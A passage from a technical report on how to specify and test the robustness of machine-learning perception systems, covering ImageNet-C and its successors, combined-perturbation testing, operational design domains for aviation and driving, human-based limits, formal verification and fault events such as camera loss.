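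The list needs variety because a remedy for one type of corruption may make a model worse on others. For example, removing noise from images before classification raised ResNet-50's mCE to 82.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich think this erased fine detail from images that had no noise, and that the loss of detail outweighed the benefit on noisy ones.

By 2025, the best networks performed much better on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues tested 58 models on a version with 16 broad classes, and average accuracy stayed close to or above 60%. Large recent networks lost little accuracy even at the highest severities. These figures are not comparable with the 2019 scores, because choosing among 16 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000.

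Li and colleagues point out that networks now learn from huge collections of web images, which contain blur, noise and compression. In one such collection, LAION-400M, they easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score may therefore mean that a network has seen the corruptions before, although the benchmark was meant to test unfamiliar ones.

LAION-C, a replacement for ImageNet-C, uses distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. One large network classified 99.8% of the clean images correctly but averaged only 57% across the six distortions. After further training on other photographs with the same distortions, it averaged 88%, so knowing the list in advance raised its accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

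Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of their time "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images. In Li and colleagues' laboratory test with 19 people, the best networks matched or beat the best participants on most of LAION-C's new distortions. But these distortions include mosaics of smaller pictures, which ordinary cameras don't produce, so a developer who needs to know how a classifier handles fog learns little from LAION-C.

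### Whether gains carry over to other corruptions

A developer can follow the rule against training on the listed corruptions and still train on something very similar. Many methods for improving ImageNet-C scores use *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph. The networks became much better at handling motion blur, which was not in their training data, because the overlays look like blur. Training on colour changes did not help with motion blur.

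To see how well such gains extend to other corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built a second list, here called ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions and used a neural network's internal features to measure how much each differed from those in ImageNet-C. They kept the ten most dissimilar and set their severities so that a normally trained network made about as many errors on the new list as on the original. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks. AugMix blends several simple image edits, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

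| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement over standard training, old list and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage on the new list, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. The new corruptions are not simply harder, since three of five other networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation did better on the new list and the other two did slightly worse.

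As with any short list, a few corruptions can strongly affect results on the new one. Removing two of its ten corruptions would leave AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian with error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training, so almost all of their advantage would disappear.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, *specification overfitting*, in which developers improve a specified measure at the expense of the main task or of other specified measures. Mintun and colleagues' overall results do not quite meet this definition, since every augmentation method still beat standard training on the new list, but some individual results do. For example, training on deliberately difficult noise reduced the error on one new type of noise from 68.6% to 35.8%, but increased it on a checkerboard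 pattern from 49.4% to 56.9%.

Developers often fail to check for such side effects. Of the 62 papers in Roth and colleagues' survey that tried to improve a specified measure, 16 included no analysis that could reveal specification overfitting. Roth and colleagues recommend holding some measures back during development. Mintun and colleagues also want a separate test set of corruptions, but they consider the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for tuning too similar to the main list to serve as one.

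### Whether gains carry over to real photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied changes not made with editing software, such as new photographs from a different source. More accurate networks usually do better on these too, so the team first fitted a trend for ordinary networks that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. A network's *effective robustness* is how far its accuracy on the new photographs exceeds this prediction. *Relative robustness* is the change in that accuracy produced by a training method.

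A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness. Suppose a network scores 80% on the standard test and 65% on new photographs, exactly as the trend predicts. After special training it scores 75% and 63%, and the trend predicts 60% on new photographs for a network that scores 75% on the standard test. Its effective robustness is now 3 points, but its relative robustness is −2 points because it recognises fewer of the new photographs than before. Among 204 models, Taori and colleagues found few with positive values on both measures and none with large values on both.

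They also found that robustness to synthetic changes often did not carry over to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion the same year. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right, since the two groups used different corruptions and photographs, and gains may carry over only where the corruptions resemble the changes in the photographs. If so, a good score on ImageNet-C's fog is evidence of robustness to real fog only to the extent that the simulated fog looks like real fog.

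### The case for a fixed list

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared list to prevent "moving goal posts" and selective reporting, since laboratories that chose their own corruptions could pick the ones their networks handled best. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) observes that testing against every possible corruption is an ill-posed problem without a formal description. Any practical test therefore uses only some corruptions, and a fixed list at least ensures that all networks are tested on the same ones. The list also made Mintun and colleagues' comparison possible, because the augmentation methods already had a common benchmark.

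The drawback of a published list is that developers know the test. Brown and colleagues warn that test data are no longer unseen once a developer has received them, and recommend new data for each evaluation. Alternatively, the developer can give the model to the evaluator, who can then keep the data secret and reuse them. A buyer could compare products on a published list, then use an unpublished list to decide whether to accept a product. The written specification can still state the types of corruption and their ranges, as long as the exact images and some of the variants remain secret.

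A fixed list can also understate robustness. Roth and colleagues cite Schneider and others, who object that ImageNet-C assumes a network has no prior knowledge of a corruption, even when it encounters the same one repeatedly. A car driving through fog for an hour records thousands of foggy frames, and its classifier could adapt to them.

### When corruptions occur together

ImageNet-C applies one main corruption at a time, but a car may drive through fog at dusk with a vibrating camera. At five severities each, the 15 corruptions give:

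- Single corruptions: 15 × 5 = 75 settings
- Pairs: 105 × 5² = 2,625 settings
- Triples: 455 × 5³ = 56,875 settings

Running all the triples on 50,000 photographs would take about 2.8 billion classifications. Order often matters, because blur smooths away noise already in the image but not noise added afterwards. Counting each order separately gives two versions of each pair and six of each triple, which makes 341,250 settings for triples alone. For a particular camera, however, most orders are physically impossible, because fog is in the scene, defocus happens in the lens, noise arises in the sensor and compression comes last. A specification that states this sequence avoids the extra versions.

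Two systems from 2026 address the remaining problem. TestifAI estimates the results of large combinations from those of smaller ones, and TESTNAV searches for the most informative combinations. Both use levels 0 to 5, where 0 means a perturbation is absent, and neither varies the order of the perturbations.

### TestifAI: estimating combinations from pairs

Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, mainly study three perturbations at a time, which gives 6³ = 216 settings. The procedure is:

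1. The user chooses perturbations and severity levels that suit the application.
2. The software tests the model on all settings with at most two active perturbations. There are 91 of these: one with none, 15 with one and 75 with two.
3. For each setting, it runs the test images in batches and stops early if the accuracy has settled.
4. It trains a *random forest*, a collection of 100 decision trees, to predict from the severity levels whether the model will classify an image correctly.
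5. The forest estimates accuracy for the 125 untested settings, and the user can ask for the average over any region, such as "blur above level 2 and brightness at level 5".

Perturbations can interact, and the forest can learn these interactions from the tested pairs. If perturbations acted independently, the forest would be unnecessary, because multiplying the separate accuracies would give the combined accuracy. A model with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy under three separate perturbations would have 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% accuracy under all three. This product is too low if, for instance, the perturbations all cause errors on the same difficult images.

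Arif, Botoeva and colleagues compared the estimates with exhaustive tests on four image tasks, including German traffic signs, and one language task. More than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. This figure overstates how well the forest predicts new settings, because it includes the settings used to train the forest. The reported overall error is below 7%, but where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, every value was a prediction and the largest error was 10.9 percentage points.

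Forests are particularly weak in that region because they average the outcomes in their training data, so they cannot predict an accuracy lower than the lowest they were trained on. Three strong perturbations together can lower accuracy more than any pair, and the forest would then overestimate the model's accuracy where failures are most common. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues recommend adding some three-way tests when testers suspect strong interactions.

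Skipping the triples saves 58% of the classifications, and stopping early raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks. The saving grows with the number of perturbations. With four, TestifAI tests 171 of 1,296 settings, and its average squared error was similar. With all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, it would test 2,701 of about 470 billion settings, but the experiments used at most four perturbations.

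### TESTNAV: searching for damaging but recognisable combinations

Average accuracy over a region of settings can hide a single important combination. The most damaging combination may not be informative either, because it may leave nothing in the image to recognise. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for settings that greatly reduce accuracy while keeping the images similar to the originals.

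These aims conflict, so there is usually no single best setting. TESTNAV searches for the *Pareto front*. A setting is on the front if no other setting is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. Suppose setting A reduces accuracy by 30 points with a similarity of 0.8, and setting B reduces it by 25 points with a similarity of 0.7. A is better on both aims, so B is not on the front. Setting C, which reduces accuracy by 40 points with a similarity of 0.6, can be on the front alongside A.

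The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II:

1. Choose 110 settings at random and measure each one's accuracy loss and similarity on the whole test set.
2. Create new settings by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and changing some levels at random.
3. Measure the new settings, reusing the results for any that have come up before.
4. Rank old and new settings together and keep the best 110. Where settings are tied, prefer those whose results differ most from the others.
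5. Repeat from step 2 until the test budget runs out.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues tried this on images, pairs of questions and two sets of programming tasks, with four perturbations for each. They tested all 1,296 settings for each task to find the true front. For the images, the front under a standard measure of structural similarity (SSIM) had 27 settings. Only nine of these used a single perturbation, so a test of single corruptions would have missed the other 18.

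The evidence for the search method is weaker. The main score measures how early a search finds the settings on the front, and random search gets about 0.5. On images with SSIM, TESTNAV scored 0.704 and the best alternative 0.557. But TESTNAV came first in only three of the eight pairings of task and similarity measure, and simpler searches scored higher in the other five. A variant that searched only for high similarity and ignored accuracy scored as high as 0.771, above TESTNAV's best of 0.730.

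TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than other searches that also found it, but it still had to test between 36% and 89% of all settings. Arif, Hartung and colleagues chose the algorithm's parameters by comparing 64 options on the same four tasks they used for the evaluation. The results may therefore be too favourable, just as tuning a network on ImageNet-C inflates its score.

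The choice of similarity measure affects which failures count as informative. When Arif, Hartung and colleagues replaced SSIM with KID, which compares the statistics of two collections of images, the front again had 27 settings, but 14 of them had three perturbations, up from four. Neither measure directly tests whether a person can recognise the object. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues found that images with the same KID score could be identifiable in one case but not in another, so someone still has to look at the images before counting a failure against the model.

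## Driving and flight: ranges taken from operating conditions

ImageNet-C's severity levels are program settings, so nobody can look up whether a particular road or airport gets level 4 fog. Engineers who build vision systems for cars and aircraft usually start from quantities they can measure, such as altitude, speed, roll angle and visibility. They record the permitted values in the *operational design domain* (ODD), the document that states the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Each continuous quantity can become a dimension of a robustness test, with its permitted limits as the bounds.

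The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry, where it covers a whole driving system. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies it to the machine learning component alone. The component's domain can be narrower than the aircraft's, so someone has to decide what happens when the aircraft is within its own domain but outside the component's.

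*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, defines the operating domain of a system that detects people on a landing pad in images from a drone's camera. The drone was tested at the German Aerospace Center. The domain covers altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees. People look too small in the image above 50 metres and too big below 20 metres. The team recorded the training images under these same conditions, so the range reflects the training data as much as the drone's task. A landing drone is outside the domain for its last 20 metres, and the specification needs to include an expected response for that part of the descent.

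Torens and colleagues turn the limits into automatic checks on flight logs, and want to eventually run the same checks during flight. Such checks work only for quantities the vehicle can measure. For example, a domain can exclude cobblestones, but a car's sensors may not be able to tell them from concrete.

### A flight envelope and its data requirements

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the parameters of an operational design domain into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe the aircraft's state. System health parameters define which faults the system must tolerate.

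The worked example uses two operational parameters, altitude and speed, with speed given as a Mach number (the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound). The altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly make up its *flight envelope*. The designers assign the takeoff part of this envelope to a machine learning component, which results in three different domains.

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude | Reason |
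|---|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Takeoff part of the envelope |
| Trained network inside it | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft | Too few recorded takeoffs below sea level |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Heavy cargo aircraft take off faster |

The component has to intercept inputs from below sea level before they reach the network. The requirements don't cover the cargo aircraft, so the designers must either exclude them or extend the range and collect more data.

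The takeoff domain has five sides, not the four that ranges alone would give it, because it leaves out the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, and no airport has a runway that high. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the list of parameters and ranges the *taxonomy* and the links between parameters the *ontology*. A car's smallest turning circle, for instance, depends on its speed. Experts can often state the ranges, but the links are much harder to write down in advance, especially where weather is involved. A tester who ignores the links may fail a system on inputs that cannot occur.

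Kaakai and colleagues derive data requirements from where a data point lies in the domain. The examples below refer to the trained network.

| Type of data | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: inside the domain | An ordinary takeoff | Perform well on examples not used in training |
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Give correct output at the limit |
| Feasible corner case: several at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Give correct output at the corner |
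| Outlier: outside the domain | A takeoff at −500 ft | Keep out of training, and intercept in use |
| Inlier: moved inside by a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft | Keep out of training, and cross-check against an independent source |
| Novelty: inside only because a parameter is missing | Unusually warm air | Keep out of training, and look for the missing parameter |

(The formal definition of a corner case asks for "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case. The examples require two.)

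Testers have to create corner cases deliberately because random sampling rarely produces them. A domain with six independent parameters has 64 corners, but only about one random sample in a million falls near any of them, if "near" means that every parameter is in the top or bottom 5% of its range.

Novelty data are the hardest to detect. At the same airspeed, an aircraft has a lower Mach number in warm air than in cold air, so a network that receives only speed and altitude can mistake one condition for the other. The example contrasts Mach 0.3 with Mach 0.225, which exaggerates the effect, because temperature alone would explain that difference only if the warm air's absolute temperature were nearly 1.8 times that of the cold air. Even when the difference is smaller, checking speed and altitude against their listed ranges cannot detect the problem, since both values are within bounds.

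### From staying in lane to a detector's pass mark

An operational design domain gives the ranges of conditions to test, but not how well a system must perform to pass. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives a pass mark for a camera system that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide. Each level of requirements is meant to follow from the one above.

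| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Keep the car in the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Never misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; extrapolate old lane markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Among others, go fewer than 94 frames in a row without detecting a marking |
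| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on either side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds are the same if the camera takes 100 frames per second. At that rate, the car travels 44 metres in 143 frames, or 1.4 seconds.

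For robustness, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into *partial operational domains*, such as highway driving in sun and highway driving in rain, and attach the model's requirements to each. They add domains until the set covers every condition that matters to the model. They also record the conditions they leave out, such as ambient temperature, which may not affect lane detection. This method sets an absolute standard, unlike the performance-drop test in the ISO draft. In their example, precision must be above 0.995 in rain as well as in sun. They do not specify how heavy the rain may be in this example, so a tester would still need a range in millimetres per hour.

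The chain from hazard to model is easy to follow in the table, but the calculation behind it is flawed. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors make further errors more likely, by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and conclude that the error rate must be below 2.7%. Multiplying 143 successive probabilities, each 1.05 times the one before, gives exactly this limit, but from the 76th frame onwards the values exceed 1 and so cannot be probabilities. Capping them at 1 would raise the limit to about 24%. The final requirement instead allows an error rate of 11.1%, which they justify by other safeguards and validation results, without a calculation.

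The other limits have similar problems. If nearly every frame contains a lane marking, a model that just meets the recall and precision limits makes errors in about 9% of frames, over three times the 2.7% from which those limits are supposed to follow. The position requirement compares a squared error with a length. A detector that is always wrong by 0.8 metres has a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres, so it would pass even though it always exceeds the 0.66-metre limit. The limit should be 0.66², or about 0.44 square metres. A reviewer can find such mistakes only because the document writes out the whole chain instead of giving just the final row.

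### Ranges for a runway detector

Cappi and colleagues work through the data part of the process for a camera-based system that finds the runway during landing. They start from the *approach cone*, the positions and orientations an aircraft may have as it descends, and use LARD, an open dataset of mostly synthetic images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revises the cone and extends it to airports with several runways.

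| Quantity | Cappi and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 148 to 5,556 m | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m, ±15° down to 2,500 m, then ±10° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24° down to 2,500 m, then ±18.5° |

The 2024 ranges contradict the same domain's requirement that the whole runway be visible in the image. They give distance to the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so at 148 metres the aircraft is already over the runway. The 2026 version measures from the start of the runway and ends the range 280 metres before it.

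It also links roll and yaw to distance, since an aircraft close to the ground should not bank steeply. If a tester used the widest limits at every distance, 46% of the sampled combinations of distance, roll and yaw would fall outside the domain.

Cappi and colleagues then translate the cone into properties of the image, such as the runway's position and size, and set four data requirements. The image source must be suitable, the labels must be accurate, and the data must be both *complete* (covering the domain) and *representative* (matching the specified distribution of each parameter). A dataset with one image per condition could be complete without being representative. The team also restricted the domain to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.

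The expected response also has to suit the later stages of the system, which look for the runway's corners inside the detector's box, so a box that cuts off a corner is dangerous. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) counts a detection as robust only if the box encloses the whole runway and has sufficient *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together. If the true box measures 40 by 30 pixels and the IoU threshold is 0.75, a predicted box that extends two pixels too far on every side passes with an IoU of 0.80, while one that fits perfectly except for a missing row of pixels fails despite an IoU of 0.97.

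Just outside the cone, a detector could reasonably report a runway or ignore it. Bougacha and colleagues define a margin where at least one parameter is beyond its normal limit but within twice that limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the cone found about 57% of those in the margin, and one trained on runways in both regions found 95%. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, the first detector did better (0.697 against 0.627) when detections in the margin counted as false alarms, and the second did better (0.694 against 0.650) when detectors were required to find those runways. The ranking therefore depends on how a detector is expected to respond in the margin, which many specifications leave out. The score Bougacha and colleagues prefer counts whichever runways in the margin give the detector the best result, and on it the two detectors are almost equal, at 0.688 and 0.698.

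### How many images cover the ranges

A simple way to cover a domain is to divide it into cells and require images in each. As an illustration, take three dimensions for the runway detector:

- Pitch from −15° to +5° in steps of 2°: 11 angles
- Distance from 280 to 6,000 metres in steps of about 212 metres: 28 distances
- Sun elevation from 0° to 90° in steps of 15°: 7 elevations

This gives 11 × 28 × 7 = 2,156 cells, or 64,680 images at 30 per cell. Adding roll, yaw, sideways angle and descent angle with only five values each would multiply the total by 625, to about 40 million images. LARD 2.0 contains around 110,000 images. Before quality checks, it has 30 images per runway from each image source, drawn at random from the whole cone, so it samples the domain without filling such a grid.

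Thirty images per cell also support only a weak claim about each cell. If the detector succeeds on all 30, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out failure rates above 5% takes 59 images per cell, or 127,204 in total. A single failure does not prove that the detector is unusually weak in that cell, because a detector that fails on 1% of images everywhere will, by chance, fail at least once in about a quarter of the cells.

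Equal steps are not always the best choice. A runway's apparent size is roughly inversely proportional to its distance, so it shrinks by 43% between the two nearest grid points and by only 3.5% between the two farthest. With the same 28 points, a tester could instead make each distance 12% longer than the one before, so that the apparent size shrinks by the same percentage at every step.

### Between the grid points

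Testing on a grid leaves the values between grid points untested, whatever the spacing. LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, so a 2° change in pitch moves a runway near the centre by about 31 pixels. A detector could find the runway at two neighbouring grid points and miss it at a pitch between them.

The tester can rule this out by showing that the output changes slowly enough. Suppose the detector's confidence is at least 0.20 above its cut-off at every tested angle and never changes by more than 0.15 per degree. Every angle is within 1° of a tested one, so the confidence stays at least 0.05 above the cut-off at every angle. For neural networks, though, the provable limits on the rate of change are often too loose to be useful.

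A proof over an interval covers every value in it. The sign classifier's brightness range, for example, has one unknown, the multiplier b, whereas a LARD 2.0 image has more than three million pixel values. As b increases, the output of a ReLU network follows a series of straight segments, so checking the ends of every segment is enough to prove that a class score never falls below a limit. The pixel boxes described earlier would be a poor substitute, because the proof could fail on images that no change in brightness would produce.

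Rotation is harder to verify because pixel values change nonlinearly with the angle. A proof tool can split a 5° range into, say, 500 intervals of 0.01°, calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel within each interval, and try to prove the requirement for every image within those bounds. If all 500 proofs succeed, no rotation of the original image within the 5° range causes a failure.

For now, the ranges over which robustness can be proved are tiny compared with operating ranges. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates a guaranteed minimum overlap between a small runway detector's box and the true one. With a brightness change of at most 0.002, about half of one step on the usual 255-step scale, the guaranteed overlap in one image of an approach was only 0.34. The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. A guarantee this low can result from a loose calculation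 as well as from a real weakness in the detector.

Size is also the main obstacle to proving robustness for industrial networks. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports proofs for an Airbus prototype against three common image changes. The method saves time because weaker changes are contained in stronger ones, so a proof for a 10% change also covers 5%, and a failure at 5% rules out a proof for 10%. The paper leaves proofs for combined brightness and contrast changes, and for larger networks, to future work.

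This method does not suit some dimensions of an ODD. A program can calculate from one image how the scene would look after a small camera rotation or a uniform darkening, but not after a change in sun elevation, because shadows move, or in distance, because nearby buildings grow faster in the image than distant ones. A proof for these dimensions needs a mathematical model of the whole scene. Each proof also starts from one image, so it does not apply to other airports. A grid can supply varied images, and a proof around each one can cover the values between grid points along the dimensions that allow it.

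### Bounding a change by what people still recognise

Operating conditions do not always tell a tester how much blur or noise a system should withstand. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose a limit based on people: if a change does not affect human recognition, it should not affect the machine's. They set two requirements:

- *Correctness-preservation*: the system's accuracy on changed images must be at least as high as on the originals.
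- *Prediction-preservation*: the system must keep its original answer as often across the whole permitted range as it does under the very smallest changes. This test needs no correct labels.

Hu and colleagues put different changes on one scale using *visual information fidelity* (VIF), an existing measure of image quality that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They define the visual change as 1 − VIF, or as zero if the change is invisible or improves the image.

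About 2,000 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. The team tested eight kinds of change, using 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each kind, and collected five answers per image, for a total of 80,000. They sorted the pairs by how much the image had visibly changed, divided them into intervals, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find the point at which people did significantly worse. The table shows six of the eight kinds of change.

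| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two contrast limits differ widely. People began to change their answers at 0.28, but their accuracy held until 0.77, which can happen if about as many answers became right as became wrong. The limits apply only to images like those tested. For the much smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, the frost limit fell to 0.61.

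The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because a small one is less likely to detect a drop in people's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 98% to 95%, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the drop about 38% of the time with 100 answers and almost always with 1,000. A smaller experiment therefore tends to set a higher limit, which makes the requirement stricter for the machine.

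None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some clearly fell short, including a network whose accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% on low-contrast images from CIFAR-10. Others failed partly because the pass rule allows no drop in accuracy and requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop to be at or below zero. ResNet-50 scored 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% with noise, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much sampling error, it would have failed even with a perfect score on the noisy images. A specification that uses this rule needs either many more test images or a small permitted drop.

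People can still recognise images with more noise, blur and frost than ImageNet-C applies at its strongest settings, but its brightness changes go beyond what people can recognise. Some network rankings also changed with the measure used. Among seven CIFAR-10 networks, the one with the highest benchmark accuracy on compressed images ranked fifth on correctness-preservation.

Human limits cannot replace an ODD. Calculating the visual change requires the original image, and a car in fog has no fog-free version of the scene, so it cannot use the measure to check whether it is still within its limits. Glancing at a single photograph is also a different task from watching a road, and the car still needs a safe response when fog is too thick for people. The two approaches work best together. The ODD determines which conditions occur, and human performance helps decide which of them require the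 system to keep its answer and which allow it to refuse.

### Whether the network has the same domain

Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, presented at the safety engineering conference SAFECOMP in 2024, challenges the assumption behind all of these ranges. Engineers describe a domain with concepts such as rain, lane markings and road users, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers. Conditions that are difficult for people may be easy for the network, and vice versa. In one of their examples, a standard detector labels street art on a building as a bus, an error that testers would not think to look for by varying weather or lighting. Ryan and McDermid argue that refining the human description and adding data will "plug a few more holes" at best, and may create false confidence.

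Ryan and McDermid would still use the operational design domain to design the system. Engineers would then examine the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works, and compare the two. If they found a gap, they would first look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and retrain the network only if the risk was serious and no better remedy existed. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is, since someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use.

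Supporters of ODDs can reply that their process already includes some of this. Kaakai and colleagues expect testing and service experience to reveal missing parameters, and they revise the domain when that happens. Cappi and colleagues suggest using explanation methods to see which parts of an image led to a detection. If a runway detector relies on the colour of the surrounding vegetation, the developers should remove that dependence. Results by cell also show where a particular network fails, in units that a pilot can understand.

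Christensen and colleagues offer another possible answer by deriving the domain from recorded data instead of expert opinion. Their method places a bell-shaped function around each recorded operating condition and combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how close condition x is to the i-th recorded one. If two recorded conditions give 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give zero, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition is in the domain if the total reaches a calibrated threshold. This method can capture links between parameters that experts miss, but it does not answer Ryan and McDermid's objection. People still choose the parameters, and the data only show where the system has operated, which may differ from where the network gives correct answers.

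The objection is strongest against using the ODD as the only source of test inputs. Street art could appear in any weather, so a tester could fill all 2,156 cells of a grid and never include it. The objection is weaker against using the ODD to state where people may use the system, because a regulator can enforce a limit of 10 metres per second but not a boundary in a network's internal representation. A specification can keep the ODD for its limits and add tests from other sources, such as searches for damaging pixel changes and collections of failures from the field.

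### Aviation guidance in late 2026

European aviation rules on machine learning are still incomplete. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, which gives guidance on the simpler levels of automation. It opened its first consultation on AI rules in November 2025. EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15, so the Act's general robustness requirement is due to reach aviation through EASA's rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the generic framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September 2026 as still moving towards such requirements.

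The industry standard that would supply much of the engineering detail is also late. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December, and lists the accompanying volume of use cases as expected in June 2027.

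Cappi and colleagues report that the draft process requires developers to characterise the domain, set data quality requirements for its parameters and trace each part of the domain to the data that cover it. In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues noted that no aviation standard yet had a process for verifying that coverage and planned to define one. Until the standard appears, an applicant who chooses 11 pitch angles and 30 images per cell has to justify both numbers to the regulator case by case.

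## Camera loss and tool failure: specified events

An operational design domain can also list faults that a system must tolerate, such as the loss of a camera. Such a fault is an event condition, with bounds on when it can start, how long it can last and how much of the system it can affect. The table gives example bounds for a self-driving car and for an *AI agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools.

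| Item | Car with six cameras | Agent that books flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A camera stops sending a picture | The booking tool returns an error |
| Onset | Any moment while driving | Any call to the tool |
| Duration | Up to two seconds | One call, or every call until someone repairs the tool |
| Extent | One camera's whole image | One tool |
| Coincidence | No other camera fails | No other tool fails |
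| Response | Treat the unseen area as unknown; stop or hand over if the picture stays away | Retry if that is safe, then tell the user that there is no confirmed booking |

Test software needs the same information in executable form. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies where each injected fault acts, what input or call triggers it, and what change it makes, such as a delay of about 15 seconds. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) schedules sensor faults in *bursts*, or unbroken runs of faulty frames.

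### Crashed cameras and lost frames

Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into one overhead map of the car's surroundings. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced two events for testing such systems on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras. In a *camera crash*, the same cameras remain unavailable over time. With *lost frames*, each camera can drop out independently at each time step.

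*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this protocol to test a method for repairing the map, but defines both events differently. The table compares its settings with those in the extended version of the benchmark, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024).

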